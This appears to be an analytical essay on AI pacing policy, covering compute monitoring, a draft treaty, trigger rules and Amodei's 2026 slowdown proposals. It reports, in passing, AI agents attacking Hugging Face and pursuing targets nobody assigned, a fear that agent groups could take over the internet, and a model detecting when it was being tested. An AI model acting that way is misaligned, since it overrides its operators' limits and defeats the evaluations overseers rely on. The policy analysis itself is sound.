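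The ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he doesn't estimate when any of these things will happen. He says nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. He therefore advises governments to act early instead of waiting for a signal that may come too late. But this advice would have sounded just as reasonable in 2020, so a government can't use it to decide how much to give up this year.

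The cost of acting is therefore crucial, and Barnett's proposals are meant to be inexpensive. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. They would keep chipmaking equipment away from countries unlikely to accept inspections. They would also fund research on monitoring, make companies report capabilities and incidents, and start talking to China. None of these steps would stop AI development. Barnett calls their costs relatively small but gives no figures, and they might be larger for a university that wants its own chips. He also mentions that early talk of restraint could backfire, since states that expect a ban may stockpile chips in secret.

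### A cluster that shrinks threefold a year

Barnett also co-wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

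Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause AI development until it proves dangerous, because nobody can predict when a training run will produce a dangerous ability. Once one does, governments would have to control the use of models as well as training, which requires more invasive measures. During the wait, chips would also keep spreading, and some states might build secret facilities.

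One of the researchers' arguments for restricting research applies equally to waiting. Their low estimate of algorithmic progress is that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. The size of cluster that inspectors have to look for would fall at the same rate. A limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years and one after two and a half. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which the researchers think would be wrong even if it were possible.

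The limit starts with some slack. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 chips needs two years to reach 10^24 operations. But after a year of threefold progress, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in eight months, and after two years, in less than three months.

Exponential growth does favour acting early in this case. A monitoring scheme that starts a year late has to find clusters a third of the size, whereas a three-month pause gains three months whenever it comes. Restrictions on research could stop clusters from shrinking further but couldn't reverse the shrinkage that had already happened. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2.

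The argument assumes that governments want very high assurance. If they only wanted to slow the largest companies, they could ignore small clusters for years, because those companies would still need enormous data centres to stay ahead.

### How long the leaders stay ahead

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, calculated how long large developers can stay ahead of small ones. A "meek" model in their sense is one that somebody trains on a small budget that never grows, such as $1,000. They assume that a model's error in predicting text is

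L = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155)

where C is effective computing power. Better chips and algorithms multiply what any fixed budget buys by about 3.9 a year. The leading developers also increase their spending 3.6-fold a year.

At first the leaders pull away because their computing power grows faster. Later the gap narrows because each further increase in computing power reduces the error by less. With these figures, the lead peaks after a little over three years, although an older scaling law puts the peak at about ten. Even under the newer law, the lead does not fall to half its peak until about nine years after the start.

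What small developers can do matters more for safety than how far behind they are. If a fixed budget buys 3.9 times as much each year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $1 million in about three and a half years and $1,000 in about eight and a half.

Gundlach and colleagues describe a possible "governance window" while a few organisations have a large lead and only they have the most powerful models. During this window, regulators can aim rules at those organisations, and trusted developers can learn to handle such models before everyone has them. But a small group could also use the window to gather power. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that limits on computing power alone will keep advanced AI from spreading, the same weakness that leads MIRI's researchers to propose restricting research. They also suggest that a safe organisation could invest heavily to extend its lead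 and gain time for safety research, so a closing window can also be an argument for speeding up.

The model is less reliable for current methods. It describes systems that learn to predict human text, and it may not hold for reinforcement learning or for models that learn from data they generate themselves. A small advantage may also decide a contest, such as one between an attacker and a defender. The evidence is also mixed. Cheap models had been catching up with the best ones on a standard test, but the gap seemed constant or growing in a comparison by model size.

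### What can be left to later AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) agree only in part that people should leave problems to AI if it will soon be much better at solving them. They expect AI systems doing research to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. This progress would bring new weapons, chances for a few people to seize power, and disputes over the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

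An aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals fit what people want, could solve some of these problems, but it can't help with any that arrive before it does. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that some solutions are feasible only before it arrives, such as agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions. Countries have more reason to promise to share power while none knows who will win. So a problem can wait if it arrives after trustworthy AI does and nothing has to be in place beforehand. One example might be designing detailed defences against a weapon that only a superintelligence could invent.

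Early steps can conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres and parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries so that no one can monopolise AI, but Barnett wants to keep the supply chain concentrated so that inspectors have fewer places to watch. A few large factories in several countries that accept inspections might serve both aims, but a government that simply resolved to "act early" on chips could easily do the wrong thing.

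### Whether there is time to respond

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem of speed by imagining that the past century had happened ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

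These policy analyses conclude that people should prepare now. Response times vary widely. The EU needed 64 months to gain its power to fine AI developers, while Anthropic brought in outside evaluators in about one month. Some responses may be too slow, but that doesn't justify the pessimistic conclusion that preparation is futile because no institution can react within a few doublings.

Quick measures can also delay a danger long enough for slower ones to take effect. Suppose a danger is four doublings away, or 17 months at METR's rate since 2023, and a law takes 22 months, as New York's did. The law would take effect five months too late. But if the leading companies agree within three months to slow progress by 30%, the remaining 14 months become 20, and the law takes effect with a month to spare. The agreement would be voluntary, though, and the companies might not keep it that long.

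Governments can also learn to respond faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend removing bureaucratic obstacles to officials using advanced AI, and building tools now that help people negotiate and make decisions. They still expect human brains and fixed institutional schedules to limit how fast governments can act.

The objection is most convincing if AI progress accelerates itself so much that the last few doublings take weeks. Nobody would then have time to pass a law or negotiate a treaty, but an inspection system already running could still be useful.

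### Whether support comes only at the last minute

A political version of the objection is that early proposals fail because nobody is frightened yet, and that only last-minute action will have enough support. One writer in the forum thread *Too Early does not preclude Too Late* argues that it can be too early and too late at once, because the dangers still seem abstract while AI companies are already powerful and many people rely on their products. On this view, there may never be a good moment to act. A reply points out that opinion can change quickly, as it did with Covid-19, and recommends preparing arguments and plans before that happens.

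The events of 2026 partly support the objection. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), Amodei thought in January that slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on. By September he was calling for it. In between, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, traces the new momentum to that attack and to televised warnings by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic.

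Some of the support came without a disaster, though. California passed its transparency law in 2025, well before the attack. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that after AI company employees published their letter asking for tools to manage the speed of AI, Anthropic endorsed it and cited its own research on recursive self-improvement. It seems mild measures can win support early, but stronger ones need a frightening event first. If so, early effort should go into mild measures and preparing the stronger ones.

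In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI in the near future, whether or not anyone has worked out how. If nobody designs workable methods now, he argues, policymakers will adopt a flawed one later. His argument depends on a scare coming while governments can still act. If the first event to frighten people is the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett's analysis implies that the best options will already be gone.

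### Trigger rules and standing powers

A trigger rule lets people decide in advance, at a calmer time, how they will respond. In 2024, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, promoted such rules for AI, calling them "if-then commitments". For example, a company might promise that if its model can guide a beginner through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company will prevent users from getting that help, and will delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can agree to such a rule, because it takes effect only once a model has the dangerous ability.

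The trigger has to come before the danger by at least the time the response takes. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 64 hours and the safeguards take six months to prepare. At METR's rate since 2023, time horizons grow 2.6-fold in six months, so the trigger should be set at about 24 hours. If measurements can be wrong by a factor of two, it should be set at 12 hours. A fixed trigger can become too late if progress speeds up. If it speeds up by a factor of 1.9, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the trigger has to move down to 10 hours even if measurements are perfect.

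Companies can also weaken their own rules. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). Such a clause makes sense for a company that fears losing customers to a reckless rival, but if every company has one, the least careful company can set the standard for all of them.

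The measurements may fail too. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then found that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. A rule that applies only when a test shows danger wouldn't cover such a case, so its drafters also have to specify what happens when the result is unclear.

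MIRI's researchers want to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, so a trigger that depends on testing a finished model may come too late for them. They would need a trigger based on earlier models or on the size of the planned training run. Either would indicate danger less accurately than a direct test, and would stop some harmless models.

Officials also need the legal power to act when a trigger is met. If legislators grant it in advance, officials don't have to wait for a new law. Barnett suggests permanent inspectors inside AI companies, like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, along with protection for whistleblowers. Governments also need ways to talk to each other in an emergency. Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

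### Slowing the growth rate

In his September essay, Amodei asks companies and governments to slow AI progress itself. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown a large group of agents working together against targets nobody had given them. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

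His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They need government help, since competition law may forbid some agreements of this kind.
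3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step includes a possible "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei models the speed limit on SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the companies could help, which is presumably why Amodei puts them first, but China would have to admit them too.

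Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are much better subjects for safety research than those of 2023. Gaining one extra year means halving the growth rate if those capabilities are one year away, or cutting it by a third if they are two years away.

The heads of rival companies welcomed the proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with it and promised to admit evaluators as well, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed work but the direction was correct (Das, 2026, *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*).

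Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, told Das that people who think they can control the speed of AI are "just deluding themselves". He conceded that less funding would slow AI down, but thought this would probably require rules and doubted that it would do much good. He would rather have more people involved in directing AI. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, told Das that competition would keep companies developing better models whatever they promised.

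The investor Gene Munster compared the likely slowdown to driving at 195 miles an hour instead of 200, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). If the growth rate fell by the same 2.5%, a year's worth of progress would take about nine days longer.

Companies have done somewhat more than that, but far less than Amodei's goal requires. The voluntary White House accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but it sets no limit on speed.

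On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel with five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving later ones. For the law, Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

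Häggström finds 14 days absurdly little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six waits under the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time Amodei wants. These totals are upper limits because Anthropic's older models could continue the research during each wait. Rivals can also keep advancing the frontier while only one company waits.

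Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even the full plan would fall short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

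### The case against early restraint

Amodei makes the most personal argument for speed. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Restraint could delay those cures, though the delay would be shorter if existing models remained available, as the draft treaty allows. 80,000 Hours argues that today's AI could still transform medicine and science. But nobody knows which cures need better models and which only need more work with current ones.

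Competition with China is the most common objection. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and refused to slow down, while the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The draft treaty's supporters partly agree. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

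The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a two-player race in which the leader may pause and the laggard may then sprint to overtake it. In the model, this danger ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The New Indian Express therefore criticises Amodei for writing much more about chip controls than about sharing information on incidents with Beijing. The criticism seems fair about willingness to stop, but chip controls could still lengthen the American lead and so leave more time for a pause. They could also make China less willing to negotiate.

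The September plan also revived concern about regulatory capture. Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, supports independent evaluations but opposes limits that the leading AI companies negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote, according to Asianet Newsable. A limit on growth rates would favor whichever company was ahead when the limit took effect, because rivals would find it harder to catch up.

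Restraint also gives governments powers that they may misuse or refuse to give up. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed treaty carries this risk, because officials would monitor computing centres and track researchers. They answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. Their halt would end only after years of success in alignment research and broad agreement that the methods work, which could take decades. An expiry date would make abuse less likely, but it could also end the halt before anyone had solved alignment.

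These objections are much stronger against some measures than others. A register of large chip clusters delays no cures and gives China no lead, and a legislature can abolish it if it proves useless. A ban on AI research could do all the harm its critics fear, so its supporters need much stronger evidence of danger than a register requires.
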